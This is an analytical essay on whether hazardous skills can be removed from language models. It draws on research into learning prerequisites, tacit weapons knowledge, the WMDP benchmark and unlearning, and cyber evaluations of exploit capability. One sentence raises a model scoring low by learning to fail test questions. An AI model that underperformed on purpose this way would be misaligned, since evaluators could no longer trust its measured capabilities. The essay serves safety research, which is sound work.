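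A progression also differs from a surmise relation, which lets an examiner infer from a student's mastery of one item that the student has mastered another. Someone at the top of a progression need not still hold the ideas at the bottom, because some of those ideas are mistakes. In *Implications of Complexity for Research on Learning Progressions*, Hammer and Sikorski describe fifth-graders investigating why puddles disappear. One boy, John, thought that evaporation involves heat and predicted that the asphalt under a vanished puddle would be hot, but it was cool. Hammer and Sikorski say that John's idea could be part of a progression if enough students had it and it helped them move forward. But a physicist who once believed the idea has since dropped it and is no worse at physics.

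Some of the lower levels of a learning progression are knowledge that experts still use, and others only helped them to learn.

### Chemistry

Mare Taagepera and colleagues were the first to apply knowledge space theory to science concepts, in *Mapping students' thinking patterns by the use of the knowledge space theory* (1997). They tested students in grades 4 to 12 on pressure, density and the conservation of matter, before and after lessons, and derived learning pathways that they called tentative. Taagepera, Ramesh Arasasingham and others later studied chemical bonding, organic chemistry and stoichiometry, which is the arithmetic of how much of each substance takes part in a reaction.

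A chemist sees a formula, a calculation and a drawing of molecules as views of the same thing. Taagepera and Arasasingham (2013) report in *Using Knowledge Space Theory to Assess Student Understanding of Chemistry* that many students have trouble connecting such representations with each other and with the concepts behind them. This is a reason to be careful with an expert's account of which knowledge depends on which. If students can carry out a calculation without understanding the concept behind it, the concept is not a logical prerequisite of the calculation, even if it seems natural to teach the concept first.

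*Mapping students' knowledge structure in understanding density, mass percent, molar mass* illustrates how researchers find these pathways. Students aged 15 and 16 at two secondary schools solved problems on density, mass percent, molar mass and molar volume, and the researchers marked each answer only as right or wrong. They then searched by trial and error for a knowledge structure that fitted the students' patterns of answers, using a chi-squared test to compare predicted numbers with observed ones. The critical learning pathways are routes through the resulting structure.

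The method is weak because so many structures could fit the data. Even six items can form 64 different sets. Every structure includes the empty set and the full set, but it can include or leave out each of the other 62, so there are 2⁶² possible structures, or more than four quintillion. A trial-and-error search can examine only a tiny fraction of them, and many others may fit as well as the one it finds. The pathways also come from comparing students who were at different points when they took the test, not from following individual students as they learned.

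Segedinac, Horvat and colleagues (2018), in *Using knowledge space theory to compare expected and real knowledge spaces*, came closer to separating logical prerequisites from typical ones. They built one prerequisite structure for stoichiometry by analysing how to solve each problem and another from students' test results. The two agreed fairly well, though not completely. This suggests that many of the usual prerequisites in stoichiometry exist because harder problems include easier ones. For example, finding a yield includes converting mass to moles. Prerequisites of this kind are about as firm as any, but the finding applies to calculations, and much of chemistry is not calculation.

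The best-known progression in chemistry covers a much longer period. In *Implications of Research on Children's Learning for Standards and Assessment*, Smith, Wiser and colleagues (2006) used research on children's reasoning to propose a path towards the theory that matter consists of atoms and molecules. Students learn that objects consist of matter, that there are many kinds of material, and that an object's properties depend on the kind and amount of material in it. In grades 6 to 8, they also learn that matter has mass and volume, exists as solid, liquid or gas, and can be an element, compound or mixture.

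This order is sensible, but it is unclear in what sense the early ideas are prerequisites. A six-year-old can memorise the sentence "everything is made of atoms" without understanding any of the early ideas. To use atoms to explain why a sealed jar of melting ice keeps its weight, though, a child has to understand that ice has weight, which looks like a logical dependence. The order of other steps may reflect only what teachers find easiest to explain first. Smith and colleagues put "proposed" in their subtitle, and a developer should treat the progression as hypotheses about order.

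### Genetics

*A learning progression for deepening students' understandings of modern genetics* (Duncan, Rogat and Yarden, 2009) proposes a comparable path for biology, from the 5th to the 10th grade. Other researchers have proposed progressions for genetics that make different assumptions about how students learn it, which suggests that there may be more than one workable order.

Later work tested ideas from these progressions on students. *Development and Validation of the Learning Progression–Based Assessment of Modern Genetics* (2017) describes a 34-question test covering 12 strands of a genetics progression. Sixty-five high-school students took it at the start, middle and end of 23 weeks of teaching. The questions proved reliable, so they can help teachers measure students' progress. The results are weak evidence about whether later ideas depend on earlier ones, because students tend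 to learn ideas in the order they are taught. To test that, researchers would have to teach some students the later ideas first.

In *Data-Driven Refinements of a Genetics Learning Progression*, Castro-Faix, Duncan and Choi (2021) interviewed sixty 11th-graders before and after teaching and used their answers to revise a genetics progression. They focused on three strands, two from classical genetics and one from molecular genetics. Researchers were still changing the levels twelve years after Duncan and colleagues' proposal, so anyone who had used an early version as a map of which ideas depend on which would have had some of it wrong.

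### Reading, tracing and writing programs

The research on programming is more useful because different groups have repeatedly tested the claim that beginners must be able to read code before they can write it. Reading includes working out by hand what a program does at each step (tracing) and explaining in plain English what the program is for.

In *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) analysed answers to the final exam of a first Java programming course, from the 38 of 78 students who gave permission. Marks for tracing loops, where the program repeats some steps, correlated at 0.63 with marks for writing code, and marks for explaining code correlated with them at 0.56. Together, the two accounted for 46% of the variation in writing marks. The researchers drew a diagram with basic knowledge at the bottom,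 tracing and explaining in the middle, and writing at the top, but warned that its arrows were not evidence of causation.

The diagram was influential anyway. Venables, Tan and Lister repeated the study in *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills* and got similar results, but found that the results depended on the type of question in the exam.

A larger replication found less support for the original order. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, analyzed results from more than 600 students on each of four exams in a Python course. They considered four skills: tracing code, explaining it, writing it, and putting jumbled lines of it in order. They fitted every diagram that connected the four skills, rather than testing just one. Among the 151 diagrams that put writing last, as Lopez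 and colleagues had, a simplified version of the original hierarchy ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th on the four exams.

No diagram was among the best on more than one exam. Fowler and colleagues concluded that none of the four skills is a "hard" prerequisite for another, as algebra is for calculus. The skills are so closely correlated that exam results can't show which comes first. The researchers suggest testing this by randomly assigning students to learn the skills in different orders.

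Pradhan Newar, Fowler and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Hierarchies with Conviction*, tried to get a direction out of exam results with a measure that, unlike correlation, is not symmetrical. For skills *A* and *B*,

conviction(*A* ⇒ *B*) = P(*A*) × P(not *B*) / P(*A* and not *B*).

Conviction is the number of students who would have *A* without *B* if the skills were unrelated, divided by the number who actually do. In the researchers' invented example, 50 of 100 students have *A* and 35 lack *B*. If the skills were unrelated, we would expect 17.5 students to have *A* without *B*, but only 5 do, so the conviction is 3.5. The same calculation for students who have *B* without *A* gives 1.625. Since the first number is higher, the researchers would call *B* a prerequisite of *A*.

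The researchers applied the measure to four exams, each with between 611 and 677 students. On this measure, tracing was a prerequisite of writing. When a student had to beat the average mark to count as having a skill, writing was a prerequisite of explaining, the reverse of the original hierarchy. When the researchers used the median instead, they found no clear relationship between writing and explaining.

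The rule for choosing a direction is weaker than it looks. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of students who have *A* and *B*, and *j* the share who have both. As long as some students have each skill without the other, multiplying out the two fractions shows that conviction(*A* ⇒ *B*) is the larger exactly when

(*b* − *a*)(*j* − *ab*) > 0.

The second factor is positive whenever students have both skills more often than chance would predict, as they do in programming, so the rule always picks the skill that more students have. In these exams tracing was mostly easier, with average marks between 78% and 99% depending on the topic, against 54% to 96% for writing. The finding that tracing comes first therefore adds little to the fact that more students could trace. This also helps explain why changing the pass mark could change the result for writing and explaining.

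The size of the measure is more informative than its direction, because a high value means that exceptions are rare. In two comparisons, some questions had no exceptions, meaning that every student who scored above the median on ordering or explaining code also scored above the median on tracing. A surmise relation requires exactly this, but the researchers had to leave these questions out because the formula would have divided by zero.

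There is also a little causal evidence. Fowler and colleagues describe a study by Kumar (2013) in which students took a code-writing test before and after practice in tracing. They used correct syntax, the grammar of the programming language, significantly more on the second test. Some of that gain may have come from having just taken a similar test. At most, the study shows that tracing helps people write code, not that they need it to learn.

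Lopez and colleagues' exam also asked students to find flaws in short programs. Students averaged 66% on a question that asked them to find eight syntax errors in a page of code, but only 25% on one that asked why programs that ran sometimes stopped with an error. Someone can spot a syntax error by knowing the rules of the language, but to explain an occasional failure they have to trace the program through the unusual case in which it goes wrong. Tracing therefore looks like a logical prerequisite for explaining such failures, at least in programs this small. The marks alone don't establish this, because the question about failures may have been harder for other reasons.

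### The objection that learning is not a ladder

Most published progressions place each student at a level, which only makes sense if students think consistently. Steedle and Shavelson (2009) tested that assumption for force and motion by comparing a progression with the view that students' knowledge comes in many separate pieces. They found that fitting students' ideas to the progression grouped beliefs that did not belong together, so two students at the same level could have quite different ideas about why things move.

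Hammer and Sikorski object to the usual method of building learning progressions. They compare learning to a double pendulum, in which one pendulum swings from the bottom of another. Two double pendulums that start in almost the same position can soon move very differently, and averaging over many of them would reveal little about how any one moves. They suggest that classrooms are often like this. The fifth-graders studying puddles discussed the cool asphalt eagerly, but when one of them, Ari, noticed that a puddle with twice as much water did not take twice as long to dry, the others hardly looked up from their reports. Ari had lower social status in the group than John, and by then everyone was at a desk with work to finish. Small accidents like these affect what a student learns next, but researchers who average over large numbers of students treat them as noise.

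This is strong evidence against a single typical order of learning, but not against logical dependence between skills. Pupils will not learn long division without subtraction, however unpredictable their progress is.

Supporters of learning progressions can reply that they never claimed all students learn in one fixed order. The National Research Council expected students to follow multiple sequences. But Sikorski and Hammer (2010), reviewing progressions for heredity, force and matter, noted that researchers who endorse this idea still tend to publish one sequence of levels. CADRE, a network of American education-research projects, lists a newer project that is developing a middle-school science progression with several intermediate pathways.

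Another reply is that levels are a useful simplification. Alonzo, Wooten and Christensen (2022), in *Learning Progressions as a Simplified Model*, acknowledge that levels assume students' thinking is coherent and consistent, but still consider them useful for designing standards and curricula. Alonzo and Elby go further. According to *Recent Progress in Learning Progressions Research*, they argue against the empirical validity of progressions but also provide evidence that teachers can benefit from them.

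That is a reasonable defence for a teacher, whose map of prerequisites can leave out routes that few students take. It doesn't help a developer who wants to keep a model from having a skill, because the model may relearn the skill by one of the omitted routes.

### What students forget

Removing a skill is more like forgetting than learning, so students who have lost a skill are a better comparison than beginners. The teaching software ALEKS has records of millions of them. Its designers count one topic as a prerequisite of another if it "must be learned before" the other. The software tests students at intervals, and each test includes one extra problem picked at random from the whole course. Researchers at the company use the answers to these extra problems to estimate how much students remember.

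*Forgetting curves and testing effect in an adaptive learning and assessment system* (Matayoshi, Granziol and colleagues, 2018) compared how students forgot two sets of topics they had learned. One set came from 286,345 tests that opened with a topic from the student's inner fringe, meaning that nothing else the student knew depended on it. The other came from 72,045 tests whose extra problem happened to be on a topic the student had learned, whether or not anything depended on it. In both sets, students forgot most in the first days, but their success on inner-fringe topics fell more sharply and took longer to level off. The researchers think this is probably because students who go on to further topics keep practising the earlier ones those topics depend on.

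In *Studying Retrieval Practice in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Matayoshi, Uzun and Cosyn (2020) examined this explanation with records from 3.9 million students of mathematics and chemistry. They compared topics that a student had since built on by learning one further topic with topics the student had only seen again in a test. To make the comparison fair, they took 67,080 students who had examples of both and randomly chose which one to count for each student. At least two weeks after learning a topic, and with other factors at their average values, students had a 65.4% chance of answering correctly if they had built on it and a 61.8% chance if they had only seen it in a test. The gap is small, but the tested topics also had an advantage, because being tested helps people remember. The researchers caution that this was not a true experiment, so something else may explain the gap.

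The benefit of extra practice at the start seems to fade over time. ALEKS sets a higher mastery threshold for topics classed as unknown to a student than for topics classed as uncertain. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Matayoshi, Cosyn and Uzun, 2022) used data from 2.2 million students to compare topics just on either side of the cutoff between these two groups. Students who had to meet the higher threshold remembered more in the first two weeks, but this advantage had largely disappeared after several weeks.

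Prerequisites therefore probably outlast the skills built on them, on average. The randomly picked topics in the 2018 comparison included some inner-fringe topics, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one. But the researchers did not test this directly by following a prerequisite and the skill built on it in the same student. Students also forget prerequisites: in the 2020 comparison, those who had learned a topic and then built on it got the earlier topic wrong about a third of the time, on average ten weeks after learning it. If some of the students who got it wrong could still do the later topic, they had needed the earlier one to learn the later one but not to retain it.

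People regularly lose an advanced skill and keep the basics under it, which is modest evidence against the argument that removal is impossible. These retention studies did not measure how quickly people could relearn the skill.

### How firm the dependences are

The firmest prerequisites are logical, such as converting masses to solve a yield problem, and a developer can find them by analysing the task. For most others, there is good evidence only that they are typical. *Learning Sequences* (2008), in which the designers of ALEKS describe how the software represents prerequisites, predicts that students' typical knowledge states will differ between countries' school systems. If a dependence holds in one country but not in another, it probably reflects the order in which schools teach the material.

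A dependence between skills is more likely to be causal if it holds across countries, courses and teaching methods. The link between tracing and writing code comes closest to meeting that standard. Researchers have found it in more than one programming language and at several institutions, but they still can't say which skill has to come first. Kumar's study of tracing practice and the ALEKS comparison provide more direct evidence about causes, but both results could have other explanations. At most, they suggest that one skill helps people gain or keep another, not that it is necessary. All this evidence comes from school and college exercises, which reveal little about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and struggle to put into words.

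A developer who asks an expert for the prerequisites of a hazardous skill is therefore likely to get a list of what students usually learn first. Removing everything on that list would deprive legitimate users of that knowledge and might still leave the skill in place.

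## What makes expertise hazardous and how much of it is shared

The argument that removal is impossible has a second premise, that legitimate work depends on the same knowledge as the hazardous skill. Even if an expert could list exactly what the skill requires, leaving out what schools merely happen to teach first, the list would not establish this premise. Whether everything on the list has a legitimate use depends on what makes the expertise dangerous.

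The danger of a hazardous skill can lie in a specific fact, in practical know-how, in the ability to combine harmless parts into a plan, or only in the purpose and the person. A bakery that doesn't want anyone to copy its famous cake could face each of these cases. A rival may lack the secret quantity of one spice, or a pastry cook's feel for when the dough is ready. A rival who has both may still be unable to organise a kitchen to bake three hundred cakes by morning. If the rival can do all of this, the bakery may object only to the name on the box.

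### Is there anything separate to remove?

The secret quantity is the easiest case. No other baking depends on it, so a model could lack it and still teach every baking technique. But removing it also protects very little, because anyone who finds it elsewhere can supply it in one line of a prompt. If the quantity is already in a dozen cookery books, removing it from one model hardly changes who can bake the cake.

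People can read many cookbooks and still bake badly, so a feel for dough is separate from what the books contain. But cooks acquire that feel by making all sorts of pastry, and a developer who removed it from a model would remove it for all those pastries too. Know-how is a counterexample to premise 2 only if ordinary work neither teaches nor uses it.

Planning is a general ability. Someone who can organise the baking of three hundred cakes has to put steps in order, notice a missing one and recover when an oven fails, and can use the same ability to run a school trip. A developer therefore cannot remove planning for hazardous tasks alone, and a model that could not plan at all would be useless for most work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability separately from particular skills in computer security. It uses narrow tasks to test single skills, and simulated networks called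 "cyber ranges" to test whether a model can sustain an attack over many steps. A developer could still make a hazardous plan incomplete by removing a fact or piece of know-how it requires, but only if the plan includes one that can be removed.

When a skill is hazardous only because of the user's purpose, the model has no separate hazardous skill to remove. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 271 additional fixes in one release with the help of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. Anthropic is nevertheless widening access to its Mythos models slowly, because their skill at reasoning about attacks also has great potential for misuse. A developer can address this kind of danger only by controlling who uses the model, as Wybitul proposes, and loses that control after publishing the weights.

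### How WMDP stands in for hazardous knowledge

A thorough public test of hazardous knowledge would itself teach that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by testing knowledge closely related to the hazardous material. Its dataset, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The dataset cost more than $200,000 to develop.

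Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, red is the hazard itself, and yellow is the specialised knowledge in between. All their questions come from the yellow level and concern precursors, components or neighbours of something red. If the hazard were a bakery's famous cake, a plain sponge would be a precursor, the icing a component, and another bakery's cake a neighbour.

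The researchers avoided red questions because a collection of them would help the people they were worried about. They dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on export controls. They also chose questions mainly about offensive knowledge, so that removing what the questions cover does less harm to people working on safety and defence.

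A low score is strong evidence that a model lacks the hazardous skill if the questions test prerequisites of that skill. Precursors and components are prerequisites if every route to the hazard requires them. Neighbours are not prerequisites, but they can still be informative. Someone who can bake one bakery's cake can often bake another's, so failing at one suggests they would fail at the other, even though neither is needed for the other. A low score on neighbouring knowledge is least reliable as evidence after a developer has tried to remove that knowledge, because the removal may leave the hazardous skill intact.

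To check whether unlearning reached beyond the published questions, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They gave these to two models before and after applying an unlearning method that sharply lowered WMDP scores. Both times, the models did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. The removal therefore seems to have extended to unpublished questions, at least in biology. The check is small, though. On 122 questions with four options, a model that guesses will typically score about four percentage points away from 25%. The private questions were also written through the same process as the public ones.

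High WMDP scores are harder to interpret than low ones because the benchmark tests facts and some know-how but not planning. Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. However, a low score may only mean that the model has learned to fail the questions.

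### Know-how that textbooks leave out

The best evidence that weapons expertise has a separable part comes from sociology. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that a society could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons while keeping its knowledge of physics. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully put into words and perhaps nobody can. For example, most people who ride a bicycle cannot explain how they do it.

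Unlike explicit knowledge, which survives in libraries, tacit knowledge survives only while people practise it and train their successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi expect that if weapons design stopped for about two generations, later designers would still have the documents but would have to reinvent much of the craft. They would not necessarily find this easier than the original inventors did.

Part of the evidence is that eminent physicists badly underestimated the job. According to a later version of the article in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, expected the theoretical problems to take three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand, many of them for engineering work whose difficulty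 the physicists had not appreciated.

Copying was also slow. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi point out that the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, despite having a spy's detailed description of an American design and some of the best physicists in Europe. That was slightly longer than the Americans had taken with nothing to copy. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it. The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers among them insisted that computer programs had not replaced human judgement, and only a few dozen people in the country had full experience of the work.

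These histories don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build a huge industry in a country devastated by war, so tacit knowledge can account for only some of the four years. In an American experiment described in Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, a weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons, gave them only unclassified information, and asked them for a credible design. They produced one. MacKenzie and Spinardi could reply that a design on paper is the part of the job that relies on explicit knowledge, but the experiment still suggests that capable people can do that part without a master to learn from.

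MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves caution that later builders would know the task was possible, which the first ones did not, and might find a cruder way of doing it. They add that some of the know-how exists in civilian industries, so it would survive even if every weapons laboratory closed. This last reservation matters most for premise 2, because it means part of the tacit knowledge is shared as well. The knowledge that only weapons designers have may be a combination of skills that other people hold separately, plus whatever the designers learned by making the parts work together.

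A society that wanted to forget a hazardous skill would also have more ways to do so than a developer does. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, skills and institutions, all of which remain in place when a developer edits a model.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. If nobody can write tacit knowledge down, a model that learned from text shouldn't have it, and the developer has nothing to remove. The user would still have to learn the craft by practice, which is a reason to doubt premise 3, that whoever has the prerequisites can gain the skill easily. But some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down. A model trained on thousands of accounts of failed experiments may well infer some of it, and Li and colleagues describe their biology questions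 as covering some types of tacit knowledge, so they evidently think models can have it. Tacit knowledge is probably an even weaker barrier in computing, where a model can practise by writing programs and running them.

### Biology and chemistry compared with computer security

Some hazardous knowledge in biology is so specialised that most students and doctors never need it, though it usually has some legitimate use. One group of WMDP's biology questions concerns a line of research that also has significant medical benefits. Li and colleagues included these questions because they believe the general public would gain little from wide access to that knowledge. Strictly speaking, premise 2 still holds, since some legitimate researchers need the knowledge. But only a small group would lose out, and the developer could verify who they are and give them an unrestricted version of the model, as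 Li and colleagues suggest.

It is less clear that hazardous chemistry can be removed without damaging general abilities. Li and colleagues paid for a purpose-built set of 412 chemistry questions, 130 of which come under the heading "general knowledge". They used the questions to measure hazards but did not try to make a model unlearn the material, because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. Their decision shows that they were not confident they could separate hazardous chemistry from the rest, but it doesn't show that the two are inseparable.

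In computer security, attackers and defenders share the most expertise in finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. A person looking for one has to read the code, guess where it will fail and test the guess, whether they intend to repair the flaw or exploit it. Removing this ability for attackers also removes it for defenders, and Li and colleagues accept that unlearning such knowledge may harm both equally.

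Attackers' and defenders' work is easier to tell apart once a vulnerability has been found. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of it. An attacker needs to do both, while a defender can often repair a flaw without an exploit, although a working one is convincing proof that the flaw is serious. If a developer could remove any part of offensive computer security from a model without losing too much useful ability, exploit development would be the obvious candidate.

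### A skill that nobody set out to teach

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic report that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, although they had not explicitly trained it to do so. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model much better at patching vulnerabilities.

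An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Given a set of flaws in Firefox, it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. If Carlini and colleagues are right about the cause, improving the shared skills was enough to close the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. In that case the gap was temporary, though it could reasonably have been taken as evidence that exploit development was a separate skill, which a developer might leave out while improving everything else.

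This would be close to the worst case for a developer, because the shared prerequisites would be coding and reasoning. Hardly any customer would give those up, and a model with enough of both would gain the hazardous skill without further training.

Independent tests support the claim about Mythos Preview's abilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached a similar level, so these abilities are less likely to come from something peculiar to Anthropic's training. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI considers such abilities increasingly a by-product of general progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes this only as a possibility.

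The cause of Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits is much less certain than the ability itself. Even if nobody explicitly trained the model to write exploits, its training text probably contained a great deal about them. Perhaps general improvements allowed the model to use that material, and would have achieved little without it. To find out, researchers would have to train a second model in the same way on text without the security material and test whether it could still develop exploits.

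### A strong coder that was weak at exploits

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ranked it third in its index of general ability, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports coding scores close to those of the best American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then jointly tested the model's offensive skills. The results were far below those of the leading American models, though CAISI (2026) describes them as preliminary.

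| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 and 73.0 |
| Coding: Terminal Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 84.6 and 88.8 |
| Coding: SWE Marathon | 42 | 35 and 39 |
| Exploits: ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits giving full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network: average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |

The coding rows compare Kimi K3 with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in that order. The other rows compare it with the most capable American models in the joint evaluation. Kimi K3 did not refuse the offensive tasks, so its safeguards can't explain the difference. Taken at face value, the results mean that a model can be excellent at programming and still lack something that exploit development requires.

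The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for what the model lacked. Michael Kratsios, a US government adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced offensive help, so the answers available for copying would have included plenty of ordinary programming and very little about exploits. The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, Moonshot accidentally ran a crude experiment in data filtering that transferred coding ability without the hazardous skill. That would be encouraging for developers who want to filter on purpose.

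The tests may have understated Kimi K3's ability. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their evaluations, and they based their estimate of its overall offensive ability on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3's output can become very unstable if the software running it doesn't pass all of its earlier reasoning back to it. That mistake would do the most harm on long tasks. But Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so the setup can't have failed completely.

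Kimi K3 may be less capable in general than its coding scores indicate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models look strong on benchmarks but generalise less well, and cites AISI's finding that they are further behind on long tasks. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the suggestion is plausible. If it is right, the weak exploits reflect a wider shortfall and are not evidence about whether coding and hacking are separate.

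Kimi K3's results are also consistent with Carlini and colleagues' account if exploit development improves abruptly once general ability is high enough, as it did between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An older open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index and 24% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 57 and 32%, and the leading American models scored higher on both. The models rank in the same order on both tests, as one would expect if the hazardous skill follows from general ability. AISI had also estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on offensive skills, and Kimi K3 came out only three months after Mythos Preview.

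These explanations lead to different predictions about Kimi K3's successors. If Kimi K3 was weak at exploits because its training data lacked material on them, a later model could become a better programmer and remain weak at exploits for as long as Moonshot kept that material out. If Kimi K3 was just below the level at which the skill appears, a later model would gain the skill as its coding and reasoning improved, even without that material.

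## Whether language models have prerequisites

The prediction that Kimi K3's successors will learn to write exploits as their coding improves is based on the assumption that a model builds advanced skills on basic ones. So is Premise 1 of the impossibility argument, that the hazardous skill depends on prerequisites. But the evidence for this assumption comes mostly from people, and a network trained on billions of documents in no particular order could learn quite differently.

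A model may need a basic skill to learn an advanced one but not to go on using the advanced one. The two skills may also rely on the same weights. Whether the basic skill is needed for learning matters most to a developer who filters training data, because a model that never acquires a prerequisite may never acquire the hazardous skill either, while whether it is needed for use matters more to a developer who edits a finished model. Shared weights are a problem for the second developer even when neither skill needs the other, because changing them can damage both.

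### A task that networks learn only with help

The clearest evidence that a network can need one skill to learn another comes from an artificial task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to determine the parity of a group of binary digits, which is whether the group contains an odd or even number of 1s.

In a smaller version of the task, the input has two switches and four data digits. When only switch A is on, the right answer is the parity of the first and third digits. When only switch B is on, it is the parity of the second and fourth. When both are on, it is the parity of all four. If the data digits are 1011, the answer is "even" for A, "odd" for B and "odd" for both together. A network that can do A and B separately can get the composite answer by combining them, since an even number plus an odd number is odd. But it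 has to learn from examples which digits belong to which switch.

The real task had four switches, each assigned four of the 64 data digits, so the composite answer was the parity of 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal amounts of the four simple subtasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples. None of another 40 networks, trained on the composite task alone, learned it within two billion examples. The simple subtasks helped even though they took up four-fifths of the training examples.

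Parity is so hard to learn because a partial solution is no better than guessing. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant digits and computes their parity will be right half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks computed the four small parities in one layer of units and combined them in the next. Consistent with this, networks with only one such layer learned the composite task more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Even these did better than networks that never saw the simple subtasks, so combining parities across layers can't be the whole explanation.

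In the experiment, leaving out the simple subtasks increased the training needed to learn the composite skill at least tenfold. This supports premise 1 of the impossibility argument. It also gives some support to premise 3, because the networks that had these prerequisites needed little training to learn the composite skill.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real skills behave this way. They point out that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text first.

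With most real skills, unlike parity, partial knowledge also improves performance. Someone who knows 15 of 16 rules of French grammar speaks better French than someone who knows none, so a learner can improve gradually without a separate lesson on each rule.

### Skills that help without being necessary

Experiments with language models have found much smaller effects. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a prerequisite by the training it saves. Skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of both needs no more data to learn B than a model trained on B alone. This definition is weak because the model may be able to learn B without A.

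One of their experiments used logic puzzles of the form "a is 1, b is the opposite of a, c is the same as b". The researchers treated finding the first, second and third values as separate skills. A model trained on an equal mixture of all three reached a given error rate on the third in 35.9% fewer steps than a model trained only on the third. Training without the easier skills therefore took about 1.6 times as many steps. If hazardous skills behaved like this, removing their prerequisites would do little to deter someone determined to retrain the model.

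Chen and colleagues found some links between skills that a teacher would expect. A model got better at writing questions about Spanish texts when three-quarters of its training examples were on related tasks, such as writing questions in English. A more surprising link was that a model learned to give the last digit of a three-digit sum in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit. For pupils the dependence runs the other way, because they add the ones first and carry to the tens.

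Whether a prerequisite order exists also depends on how researchers divide up the material. Chen and colleagues found 97.4% of all possible prerequisite links when they sorted one dataset by type of instruction, but only 3.9% when they sorted a collection of legal texts by source. Even a random division produces links in every direction, because each part teaches much the same things as the others. Such a link may therefore mean only that two sets of examples have a lot in common.

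Researchers can also take the links from a school curriculum. In *CurLL*, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,300 abilities that two educational frameworks expect of young children, and had a language model predict which were prerequisites of which. Most links in the skill graph run from earlier school stages to later ones, but a few run backwards. One makes a second-stage English skill a prerequisite of a first-stage science skill, which the researchers acknowledge is an error. Backward errors like this are easy to spot, but a mistaken link from an earlier stage to a later one would look just like a correct link.

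### Losing the basic skill and keeping the advanced one

Kalyan and colleagues also trained a small model (135 million weights) on texts for successive school stages and compared it with one trained on the same texts in random order. The model that followed the school order did better on the later stages but worse on the earlier ones. The researchers found this counterintuitive, since the later skills are supposed to require the earlier ones.

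The skill graph offers a partial explanation. The model lost most in physical development at the initial stage and in digital literacy at the next, and these two skills had the fewest links to later ones. Students using ALEKS also forget a topic faster when nothing else they know depends on it. But two skills are weak evidence, especially since a language model predicted the links. A language model also graded the answers, partly on how well they suited the age group, so some of the apparent forgetting may be a change in style.

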